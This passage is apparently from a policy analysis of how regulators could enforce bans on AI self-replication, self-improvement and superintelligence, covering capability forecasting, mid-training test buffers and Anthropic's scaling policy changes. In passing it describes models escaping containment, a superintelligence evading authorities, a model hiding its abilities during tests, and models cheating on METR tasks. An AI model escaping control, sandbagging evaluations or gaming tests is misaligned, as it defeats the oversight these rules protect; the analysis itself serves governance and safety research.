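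The first case is an ordinary dangerous model, such as one that is very good at hacking but does nothing to improve itself or spread. If the developer keeps it isolated and plans to release it on day 90, *H* is 90 days and the response comes with 45 days to spare. If the developer gives it to its own engineers on day 20, with internet access and loose monitoring, *H* could be as short as 20 days. Only the developer's handling of the model differs between the two scenarios.

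This assumes that the first test finds the capability. The developer has time for only two tests before release, because a third result would arrive on day 91. If each test has a 50% chance of finding the capability, the chance of finding it in time falls to 75%. In practice it would be lower, since a test that misses a capability once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

For a self-improving model, *H* depends on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose the developer starts using it for research on day 7, the next generation of models would normally take 120 days to build, and nobody could contain that next generation. If the model multiplies research speed by *s*, the next generation is ready on day 7 + 120/*s*.

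| Research speed | Successor ready | Compared with a response on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Day 127 | 82 days to spare |
| 2 times | Day 67 | 22 days to spare |
| 3 times | Day 47 | 2 days to spare |
| 4 times | Day 37 | 8 days late |
| 10 times | Day 19 | 26 days late |

The same inspection schedule works comfortably at twice the normal speed but fails at four times the normal speed. The problem gets worse if each successor works faster than the last. If the first took 60 days, the second 30 and the third 15, the developer would finish three generations by day 112, and a monthly test could miss a whole generation. Steady halving is probably unrealistic, because experiments still need chips and people still have to check results. The assumption that nobody could contain the next generation is also pessimistic. But the table shows why a fixed testing interval suits a danger that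 stays the same, and why a regulator would want a research model tested before it starts work rather than every four weeks.

### Why the answer differs for each banned capability

| Prohibited capability | What starts the danger | When harm becomes irreversible | Can discovery after training be in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Running the model with a route to other computers | When a copy runs where nobody can find or reach it | Yes, if the developer tests the model in isolation first |
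| Self-improvement | Putting the model to work on AI research | When a successor is beyond control, or its methods have spread | Probably, if the speed-up is modest and tests come before use |
| Superintelligence | Running the model at all, perhaps even in a test | When the authorities can no longer stop it | Nobody should rely on it |

A model that can copy itself is harmless on an isolated machine, but once it escapes, *R* may have no upper limit. Copies in the Palisade trial spread within hours, though only to machines the researchers had left vulnerable. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers stopping a dangerous self-spreading model by shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He notes that even these measures might fail. He also accepts that some replicating models could spread widely without being able to do large-scale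 harm. A weak model that escapes may be no worse than a persistent computer virus, so late discovery matters most when the model has other dangerous skills.

Much of the danger from self-improvement comes from what the model discovers. A model that can do AI research needs relatively few chips to produce better training methods, and those methods can fit in a document. If the developer detects the capability after three months of internal use and deletes the weights, it still has the model's discoveries, and so does anyone it has told. Deleting the weights before the model has done any work would avoid most of this problem.

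The assumption that officials can respond at all is weakest for superintelligence. By the British draft's definition, it could disable or evade the army, the police and the government, which would have to carry out the response. Detection is also doubtful, because such a system might recognise a test and hide what it can do. An isolated machine might still hold it, but in July far less capable agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. Officials might have weeks to deal with a model that merely outperforms people in most fields, but if a model could overpower them, they could count only on discovery before it is finished.

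## Can capabilities be forecast before training?

Before a training run begins, forecasts are the only evidence about the model it will produce. If they were accurate enough, a regulator could block the runs that would lead to a breach and allow the rest, even though a model can't be tested before it exists. Forecasters are good at predicting a model's average performance on the task it trains on. They are much worse at predicting whether it will have a particular ability, which is what a regulator would need to know to enforce a capability ban before training.

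### What scaling laws predict

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) during pre-training. Researchers calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 1.0 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.9 means about 41%.

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training grows. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the form

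*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*ᵇ + *c*,

where *C* is training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and *c* is the loss that would remain however large the run. OpenAI worked out the three constants from small models trained in the same way, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula then gave GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code very accurately.

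Fitting such a scaling law accurately can take many training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters (weights) under many settings, such as how fast the weights change. They got an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 settings for each size, but no law was visible when they tried only four. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to much larger models.

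A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall because the model has got slightly better at everything or a lot better at one thing. A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into specific abilities. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored among the bottom 10% of candidates and GPT-4 among the top 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 report contains no forecast of that change.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's ability to write short programs, which it measured with a set of problems called HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems because it couldn't estimate very low success rates from small models. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts were close for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The inability to forecast the hardest problems is a serious gap for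 a ban, because smaller models would normally lack a prohibited capability almost entirely.

Other abilities surprised OpenAI. GPT-4 reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was a good decision, including cases where a good bet lost through bad luck. Larger models had been doing worse at the task than smaller ones, so anyone extrapolating would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still.

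Neither of OpenAI's successful forecasts strictly preceded the training run. The company predicted the loss shortly after the run started and registered its HumanEval forecasts before the run ended, using no results from the run for either. A regulator deciding whether to allow a run would need forecasts before it started.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones suddenly have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks as examples. Models do no better than chance on such tasks up to a certain scale, and then do far better. If dangerous capabilities behave this way, tests on smaller models give no warning of them.

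Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in capability can come from the scoring. If a model gets credit only when its whole answer is exactly right, its score can stay at zero while parts of its answers steadily improve. Scoring the same models by the probability they give to each correct token turns many of the jumps into smooth curves.

The effect is strong for tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and a single failure ruins it. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of completing one step, raised to the 30th power.

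| Chance of success at each step | All 30 steps | Only the last 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 90% | 4% | 35% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% |
| 99% | 74% | 90% |

A small improvement on each step of a long task can greatly raise a model's chance of completing it. If a task has 30 steps that must all succeed, a model that improves from 90% to 99% on each step goes from a 4% to a 74% chance of completing the task. Autonomous replication is this kind of task because each of its stages takes many actions. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict progress on the parts even if the ability to do the whole task seems to arrive suddenly. Consistent with this, the UK AI Security Institute found that success on separate replication tasks rose steeply, but it still doubted that models could complete the whole sequence in the real world.

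Forecasting each step does not give a precise forecast of the whole task, however, because small errors compound. If a forecaster predicts a 95% success rate at each step, give or take two points, the chance of completing all 30 steps could be anywhere from 11% to 40%. The steps are also not independent. A model that notices and repairs a failed step will complete more tasks than multiplying the step success rates would suggest, and this ability to repair mistakes may improve quickly.

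Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer on two standard benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense, and still found sudden improvements. It also notes that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. This is true of a ban on replication, since a model that completes 29 of the 30 steps has not copied itself.

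Some apparent jumps in capability come from testing too few models. According to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump if researchers have only about five models spread over a huge range of compute. With dozens of models, Ruan and colleagues found smooth curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words.

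These explanations make emergence less mysterious, but they don't make most abilities easy to forecast. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On others, performance jumped, fell, or fell before it rose. Forecasters can often find a smoother measure after a jump, when it is clear which parts of the task mattered, but a regulator would have to choose the measure beforehand.

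### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast when an ability will appear by using models that don't yet have it. They took checkpoints of a small model that scored no better than chance on a benchmark and fine-tuned them on that task with varying amounts of data. With more fine-tuning data, the ability appeared in weaker models. They extrapolated this trend back to almost no fine-tuning to predict how much pre-training an ordinary model would need to do the task. On four benchmarks, the predictions were close to the point at which larger models gained the ability.

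The method can forecast only over a short range of compute. On the two benchmarks where it worked best, it gave correct warnings from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On the other two, it needed models trained with about half. If developers followed the rule of thumb of raising training compute no more than threefold at a time, they would be warned before the ability appeared on the first two benchmarks but not on the other two. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this range falls far short of the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI managed for abilities its small models already had.

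They also tried the method on APPS, a set of programming problems that the LLaMA 2 models almost always failed. It predicted that the ability would appear in a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction. A regulator using that forecast would not have known whether to expect the ability in a model with 250 billion parameters or only in one twice that size.

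Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with the same problem by making the test easier. They gave weak models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some words hidden, and measured how scores rose as they revealed more. In a variant, a stronger model influenced the weak model's choice of words. They then fitted one formula relating scores to model size and the amount of help, and set the help to zero to forecast how a larger model would score on its own.

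The researchers' main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models that differ mainly in size. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, then forecast how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The large model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within three percentage points of that. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when fitted to models trained with up to a tenth of the large model's compute.

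Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method did worst when it extrapolated from two small Qwen2.5 models, predicting a score near 100% for a larger one that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by three points.

This is a large improvement, and at least on these tests it weakens the claim that a capability can't be forecast from models that lack it. But the largest Delphi model used 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the US bill's pause would begin. The accuracy also depended on repeated training runs. When the researchers used only the original run for most sizes, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Developers would have to pay to train several versions of each small model to get the lower error.

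The method also needs benchmarks with checked solutions that a model can follow, and these get harder to write as models improve. For superintelligence, there would be no solutions to reveal. Autonomous replication is more promising, because engineers can write down every step of a successful copy. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there. The last column of the earlier table shows why this might work. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes all 30 steps about once in 800 attempts, but completes the last ten about once in nine.

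Starting partway through a task would also save money. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. If a model succeeds once in 800 attempts, observing one success would cost at least $2.4 million on average. But so far they have tested hints only on single-question benchmarks, not on tasks that take many actions or on dangerous capabilities.

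### Forecasting from families of existing models

Ruan and colleagues used models that other people had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80%. They then fitted formulas linking these factors to performance on harder tasks, using the 47 models with the least training compute, and predicted the results of the other 30.

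*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* predicted models' abilities accurately. Its predictions were much better than those based on training compute alone, because families of models differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The paper's formulas, published in May 2024, were still accurate when tested four months later on 20 newer models, including the very large Llama 3.1 405B. The paper also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents from the results of weaker models.

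But the method predicts a new model's result on one test from its scores on the simpler benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. Within one model family, general ability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer scaling up an existing recipe could estimate those scores before training. A developer with a new recipe would first have to train a few small models with it. The method is still useful for deciding which tests to run on a finished model, and a regulator could use it to spot a suspiciously low result on a dangerous task.

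### Forecasting agents by date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a new model's release date to forecast its benchmark scores without needing any scores from the model itself. Release dates are public, while most leading developers no longer disclose training compute. The date also reflects both better methods and more compute. The team compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score from release date or compute. Two predicted the score directly, and the other four first estimated the model's general ability, using either its Arena rating or a combined score from several benchmarks.

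To test each method on past data, they sorted 38 models by date, fitted the method to the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the best models in the next group. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, with large errors weighted more heavily.

| Route to the predicted score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
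| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Some of these tests covered forecasts only about two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of a year or more. They also used ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues then applied the date-and-Arena method to agents, using SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs. For January 2026, they forecast a score of 87% if developers worked hard on elicitation and 54% with a simple set of tools.

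Their central forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026 with strong elicitation and January 2028 without it, a difference of 22 months. Elicitation already mattered for existing models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Anyone forecasting a capability for a ban would have to forecast both the model and the quality of the tools people will later build for it.

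Pimpale and colleagues' widest range was for RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research engineering and is therefore the closest of their benchmarks to self-improvement. They thought agents would probably match human experts on it around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Given an interval of almost eight years, a regulator could justify either refusing every large run immediately or doing nothing for years. The team also expected its forecasts to be too cautious because they did not account for models that compute for longer before answering.

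METR's time horizon offers a longer trend. If a horizon starts at *h* hours and doubles every *d* days, after *t* days it is

*h* · 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose a law set a threshold at one month of skilled work, or 167 hours, and a model had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, close to the 11.3 hours that METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual scoring. In METR's data from January 2026, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Others have since estimated a doubling time closer to four months, and the longer trend since 2019 gives about seven months, taken here as 207 days.

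| Doubling time | Horizon after one year, starting from 12 hours | Time to reach 167 hours | Horizon after one year, starting from 71 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 206 hours | 11 months | About 1,220 hours |
| Four months | 96 hours | 15 months | 568 hours |
| 207 days | About 41 hours | 26 months | About 241 hours |

Starting from 12 hours, the best model crosses the threshold within a year only at the fastest rate. The last column starts from METR's other figure for Sol, which excludes the attempts in which the model cheated, and there the best model crosses within a year at every rate. The forecast therefore depends as much on how METR scores cheating as on whether the doubling time is three months or seven.

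Even a perfect trend line would show only how capable the best model will be at a given date. If several companies start large training runs in the same quarter, a regulator can't use the trend to tell which of them will produce a model with the prohibited capability. A government could use it to decide when to have inspectors and secure test facilities ready, which requires much less precision.

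### Rare successes and early signs

Some forecasting methods start from an existing model. They can't help decide whether to begin a training run, but they could reduce the testing needed afterwards.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to use a small sample of requests to predict how often a model would do something harmful over a very large number of them. A prompt that seems to fail may still produce the harmful behavior once in every few thousand tries. The researchers estimated that probability for each prompt in the sample, measured how the highest probabilities grew as the sample got larger, and extended the pattern. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

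With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. In a related test, the method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method that Jones and colleagues tested against it. Underestimates are the errors that would lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model. The forecasts also assume that later prompts resemble those in the sample, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for a determined attacker or a model acting on its own in an unfamiliar setting. Still, the method suits replication fairly well, because a model that rarely succeeds but runs as thousands of copies may need only one success.

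Changes inside a model during training could be used to forecast an ability before it appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models on an artificial language and watched for the ability to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. A simpler component, which attends to the previous token, formed first. Its appearance predicted when the full ability would arrive, typically 975 training steps in advance, or about 15% of the run.

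Howe then built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful for its own sake. The component formed in all ten models that could never gain the full ability, so every one of them set off a false alarm. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms. This is careful work by a single researcher, and Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities whose early signs researchers already understand. Nobody has identified the early internal signs of skill at AI research, so a developer can't watch for them.

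Language models don't yet appear to be good at this kind of forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the simple rule of predicting no change in a run's score. None of the models beat this rule when results from all the data sources were combined. Where scores were flat, the models forecast gains that didn't happen. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full background of a run increased its error by 27%.

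### Expert panels and developers' own forecasts

People have also been wrong about the pace of progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%. A Google model reached about 50% that month. The forecasters were looking less than a year ahead and underestimated progress, which is the kind of error that would matter for a ban, though one miss doesn't prove a general bias.

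Experts also disagree about when AI will reach the capabilities that the bans concern. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Their draft treaty doesn't rely on such estimates, and they give the uncertainty as a reason for its low compute limit.

Developers know more than outsiders about their next training run because they have the small trial models and the planned recipe. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Three years later, OpenAI mentioned no such forecast in its posts about GPT-6 Astra, though it may have made one privately. A private forecast can help the company prepare, but nobody else can check afterwards whether it was right. A regulator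 would need a record of checked forecasts to trust the next one.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, agree to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates, and must explain their assumptions. The estimate gives officials some notice, but it covers the company's models as a whole. The company doesn't have to predict what a particular training run will produce, so a surprising model wouldn't necessarily prove the estimate wrong.

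### How accurate would a legal trigger have to be?

How accurate forecasts must be for a law to use them depends on what happens to the runs they flag as dangerous. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 planned runs, five of which would produce a prohibited capability, and its forecasts flag 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 dangerous runs and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the flagged runs would be harmless.

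Forecasts that accurate would be a sound basis for requiring extra tests during the run, because a harmless project would lose only some time and money. If officials refused every flagged run, they might want at least half of the refused runs to be dangerous. They would then have to flag fewer than about 5% of harmless runs, and whether even that was acceptable would depend on how much harm wrong refusals did. A court that treated a flag as proof of guilt, and wanted to be 95% sure, would need fewer than about one in 400 harmless runs to be flagged.

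Missed dangerous runs matter more to supporters of a ban. In the same example, the regulator would approve about 86 runs, and on average about one approved run in 170 would produce the prohibited capability. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the forecasts would have to catch about 98% of the dangerous runs. No published method has shown anything close to this for a prohibited capability. Published forecasts predict benchmark scores, usually for models far smaller than the leading ones or over periods of a few months.

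A regulator could compensate for inaccurate forecasts by refusing training runs even when their forecasts are well below the legal limit. Suppose a law forbids models that succeed at a replication test more than half the time, and forecasts are typically off by 8.2 points, as with the best method that Pimpale and colleagues tried. If errors followed a bell curve, the regulator would have to refuse any run with a forecast above about 36% to be 95% sure that an approved model would be legal, or above about 25% to be 99.9% sure. Real forecasts have more extreme errors than a bell curve predicts, such as the Qwen2.5 forecast that was almost 90 points too high, so the safe margin would be larger.

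Legislators could also choose tests whose results are easier to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calls for evaluations designed from the start so that scores change predictably with scale. For replication, a test could give credit for each completed step and for finishing from a later starting point. A law could then set its limit on that smoother score, at a level that models reach before they can complete the whole task. However, developers might train for the score, which would weaken its connection to real replication.

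Forecasts, like doubtful test results, could also be used as evidence that a developer who went ahead anyway was reckless. If a law relied on this without requiring forecasts, companies would have a reason not to make them or not to write them down.

Forecasting is more reliable when a regulator wants to know that a run will not produce new capabilities. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody could have named those abilities in advance. Because scaling laws predict loss best, a developer could show that a planned model's loss will be no lower than that of a model evaluators have already tested thoroughly. A regulator could then approve the pre-training run with some confidence. This argument fails if the developer changes the training data, and it doesn't cover what reinforcement learning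 and better tools will add after pre-training.

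## Can tests during training give warning in time?

During a training run, a developer can test the unfinished model instead of relying on forecasts. A checkpoint with the prohibited capability is already a breach, so developers who want advance notice set a warning threshold, a lower level of capability that the model should reach first. The gap between this threshold and the prohibited level is called the buffer.

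Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's first set of rules on dangerous capabilities, contains an early and unusually precise version of the method. Anthropic meant its tests to cover both the risks of releasing a model and what it called containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. A capability ban is aimed at containment risks.

### How staged testing works

1. The developer saves a checkpoint when the run reaches a set point.
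2. Testers try to elicit everything the checkpoint can do, which usually means fine-tuning a copy of it and giving it tools.
3. They compare the results with the warning threshold.
4. If the checkpoint is below the threshold, training continues to the next set point. If it has reached the threshold, the developer holds the run. If it is already past the prohibited level, the developer stops and secures every copy.

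In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including partway through a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where tests give warning and the point where a model becomes dangerous. To measure effective compute, it proposed tracking something that improves steadily with scale, such as the model's loss on a fixed set of text. Testers could start with a quick multiple-choice test and move on to slower ones only if the model did well.

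If a test gave a warning before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a better test and resume training. Otherwise, it would resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the level of concern, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

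A ban would make the fourth step much harsher. Anthropic could end a pause by improving its security, but no safeguard would make a prohibited capability legal. Under a ban, a developer that triggers a warning would have to abandon the run, change what the model is learning, or persuade a regulator that the model will stay under the limit. Developers would therefore have more reason to set the warning threshold high and test less rigorously.

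### The condition for an early warning

Suppose the model reaches the warning threshold at an effective compute of *W*, and the prohibited level is *b* times higher, at *bW*. The developer tests each time effective compute has risen *k*-fold. In the worst case, one test falls just short of *W* and finds nothing, and the next comes when the run has almost reached *kW*. Better tools or further fine-tuning may later improve the model by as much as a *u*-fold rise in effective compute would. That brings it to *kuW*, so the warning comes in time only if

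*k* · *u* < *b*.

If training continues during the test, the growth over that period is another factor on the left.

With Anthropic's figures, *k* is 4 and *b* is 6. If nothing improves the model later, *u* is 1 and the condition holds, because 4 is less than 6. That leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5 to cover both growth during testing and any later gains.

Suppose a training run uses a constant number of chips for 90 days, and the model would reach the prohibited level on the last day. It passes the warning threshold on day 15, when it has used a sixth of its final compute. If a test just before day 15 found nothing, the next test, after a fourfold rise in compute, falls just before day 60. That leaves 30 days to finish testing and act. Testing at every threefold rise, the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, would move the second test to just before day 45.

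Suppose methods invented after the test improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. Someone could then raise the checkpoint from day 18 to the prohibited level, so the test on day 60 is six weeks late. If the methods match a twentyfold increase, a checkpoint from day 5 is enough, ten days before the model reaches the warning threshold.

| Later gains (*u*) | *k* · *u* with tests every fourfold rise | Is it below a sixfold buffer? | Longest interval a sixfold buffer allows | Buffer needed with fourfold intervals |
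|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 4 | Yes | Under 6-fold | Over 4-fold |
| 2-fold | 8 | No | Under 3-fold | Over 8-fold |
| 5-fold | 20 | No | Under 1.2-fold | Over 20-fold |
| 20-fold | 80 | No | None is short enough | Over 80-fold |

With fivefold gains, the developer could keep the sixfold buffer by testing at every 20% rise in effective compute, or about 13 times over a tenfold scale-up. With twentyfold gains, the sixfold buffer would be too small even with continuous testing, and the developer would need a much larger one. An eightyfold buffer would set the warning threshold at just over 1% of the prohibited model's effective compute, and companies have probably already passed that threshold for some of the banned capabilities.

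### How large are the later gains?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for improving a model after its main training run. To compare methods that help with different tasks, it expresses each one's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would improve the model by the same amount. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP learns to use a calculator and then matches a model without one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is five. Most of the methods studied gave a gain of more than five, and some more than twenty.

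| Method | Equivalent rise in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9-fold on many benchmarks | None |
| Running the model as an agent that explores and revises its attempts | Over 10-fold on a programming benchmark | None |
| Fine-tuning it to use a search engine, calculator and other tools | Over 20-fold on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% |
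| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26-fold on school mathematics | About 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67-fold on hard mathematics, about 5-fold on easier science | About 10% |

The one-time costs are small, but some methods make the model much more expensive to run. The agent in the table used about 80 times as much computing per answer. That expense matters to a company serving millions of customers, but it matters less to a thief or a regulator, who needs the model to succeed only once.

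These figures probably overstate *u* for a well-run test. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. A high figure can also mean that extra training compute does little to improve scores on that benchmark. Their estimate of the gain from step-by-step reasoning was much lower when they used a different set of models. Most of the gains are also narrow. For example, a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic but no better at breaking into computers. And *u* includes only gains from methods that testers left out. If they already use step-by-step reasoning, agents and tools, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, *u* covers only methods that nobody has yet invented or thought to try.

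However, Anthropic admitted in the update log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that some of its 2024 tests had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low. But if the original estimate for step-by-step reasoning were even roughly right, omitting it would have used up the whole sixfold buffer.

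There are also reasons to expect larger gains in future. Developers can combine methods, although Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains don't simply multiply. Larger models often benefit more from these methods, so a buffer based on tests of a small model may be too small for its successor. The survey also predates the current practice of training models at length to reason, which has made the later stages of development more important.

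In 2023 Anthropic included the known methods in its definition of a dangerous model. A model counted as dangerous if it already had the capability, or would gain it through further work that used the best techniques the company knew at the time and cost less than 1% of the model's total training cost. Such a limit would be one way to define "easily" in the American sponsors' earlier wording, which covered any system that someone could easily modify into a superintelligence. Most of the methods in the survey cost less than 1%, but the cleaned scientific papers cost about 10%, so a 1% limit would have excluded the largest gain in the table.

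Methods invented after a model is trained create a legal problem as well as a technical one. If a ban covers whatever a model could do with competent tools, anyone who publishes a better agent program could make a lawful model, and every copy of it, prohibited overnight. Legislators could avoid this by judging a model by the methods known when its developer trained it. They would then need a separate rule for old models that have become dangerous, and developers would have to retest their models from time to time. Anthropic retested its own models every three months, but if a model's weights are already public, retesting it can't lead to any useful response.

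### When capability doesn't rise smoothly

The condition measures the buffer in effective compute, but a test gives a success rate. To convert one into the other, the developer has to know how steeply the success rate rises with effective compute.

Suppose a law forbids models that succeed at a replication test half the time, and a regulator sets the warning threshold at 10%. Suppose also that success follows a standard S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If going from 10% to 50% takes a sixfold rise in effective compute, testing at every fourfold rise gives warning. If the curve is twice as steep, going from 10% to 50% takes only about a 2.4-fold rise, so a run could pass both thresholds between one test and the next. Steep curves are most likely for long tasks in which every step must succeed, such as replication.

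Anthropic ran into this difficulty within a year. In the same update log, it reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer, so it had relied on rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

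A developer can build in some caution without knowing the capability curve. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. These low bars give an earlier warning, but the developer still doesn't know how much earlier.

Checkpoints can also mislead testers about how far the model's capabilities have advanced. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model partway through training may be weaker than its compute suggests, because performance may not rise in step with compute and the model has not yet gone through slow, expensive stages of fine-tuning. It promised to do some fine-tuning before each mid-training test, and considered doing all of it at higher levels of risk. Full fine-tuning gives the best estimate, but it also makes every tested checkpoint close to a finished model.

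### What companies have promised

Anthropic has loosened its testing schedule twice since 2023.

| Version of the policy | When Anthropic tests or reports | Buffer | If the model needs safeguards that aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold, as an aim | Pause training |
| October 2024 | Tests at every fourfold rise, or after six months of later improvements | No fixed size | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime |
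| February 2026 | Reports on risk every three to six months | None stated | Delay development in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic made the first change partly because, as its policy changelog explained, the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. One round had finished three days late, and the company said the extra time had let its testers draw out more of the model's ability. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to set an exact buffer. That reason is honest, but the change removed the only number that outsiders could have used to check the argument. The 2024 policy also softened the response if a model needed stricter safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic would then "act promptly to reduce interim risk to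 acceptable levels".

The distance to a threshold then became harder to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But in the reports, called system cards, that it published with this model and the earlier Opus 4.5, the company said that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. A company in that position cannot show that a model is below the threshold by any particular factor.

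Later that month, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced tests at fixed intervals with published risk reports. These cover the models Anthropic has released and models in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks. The reports are useful for judging models already in use, but they would ordinarily not cover a checkpoint in the middle of a training run, which nobody is using yet. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks, but the model may have gained the ability before that determination.

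Anthropic's commitment to delay now depends partly on its competitors. If it is clearly in the lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model until it has such an argument itself. It reasons that a careful developer that pauses alone may only let careless ones set the pace. This is a reasonable worry about voluntary promises, and it supports a legal requirement, since a law could make every developer it covers test and pause on the same terms.

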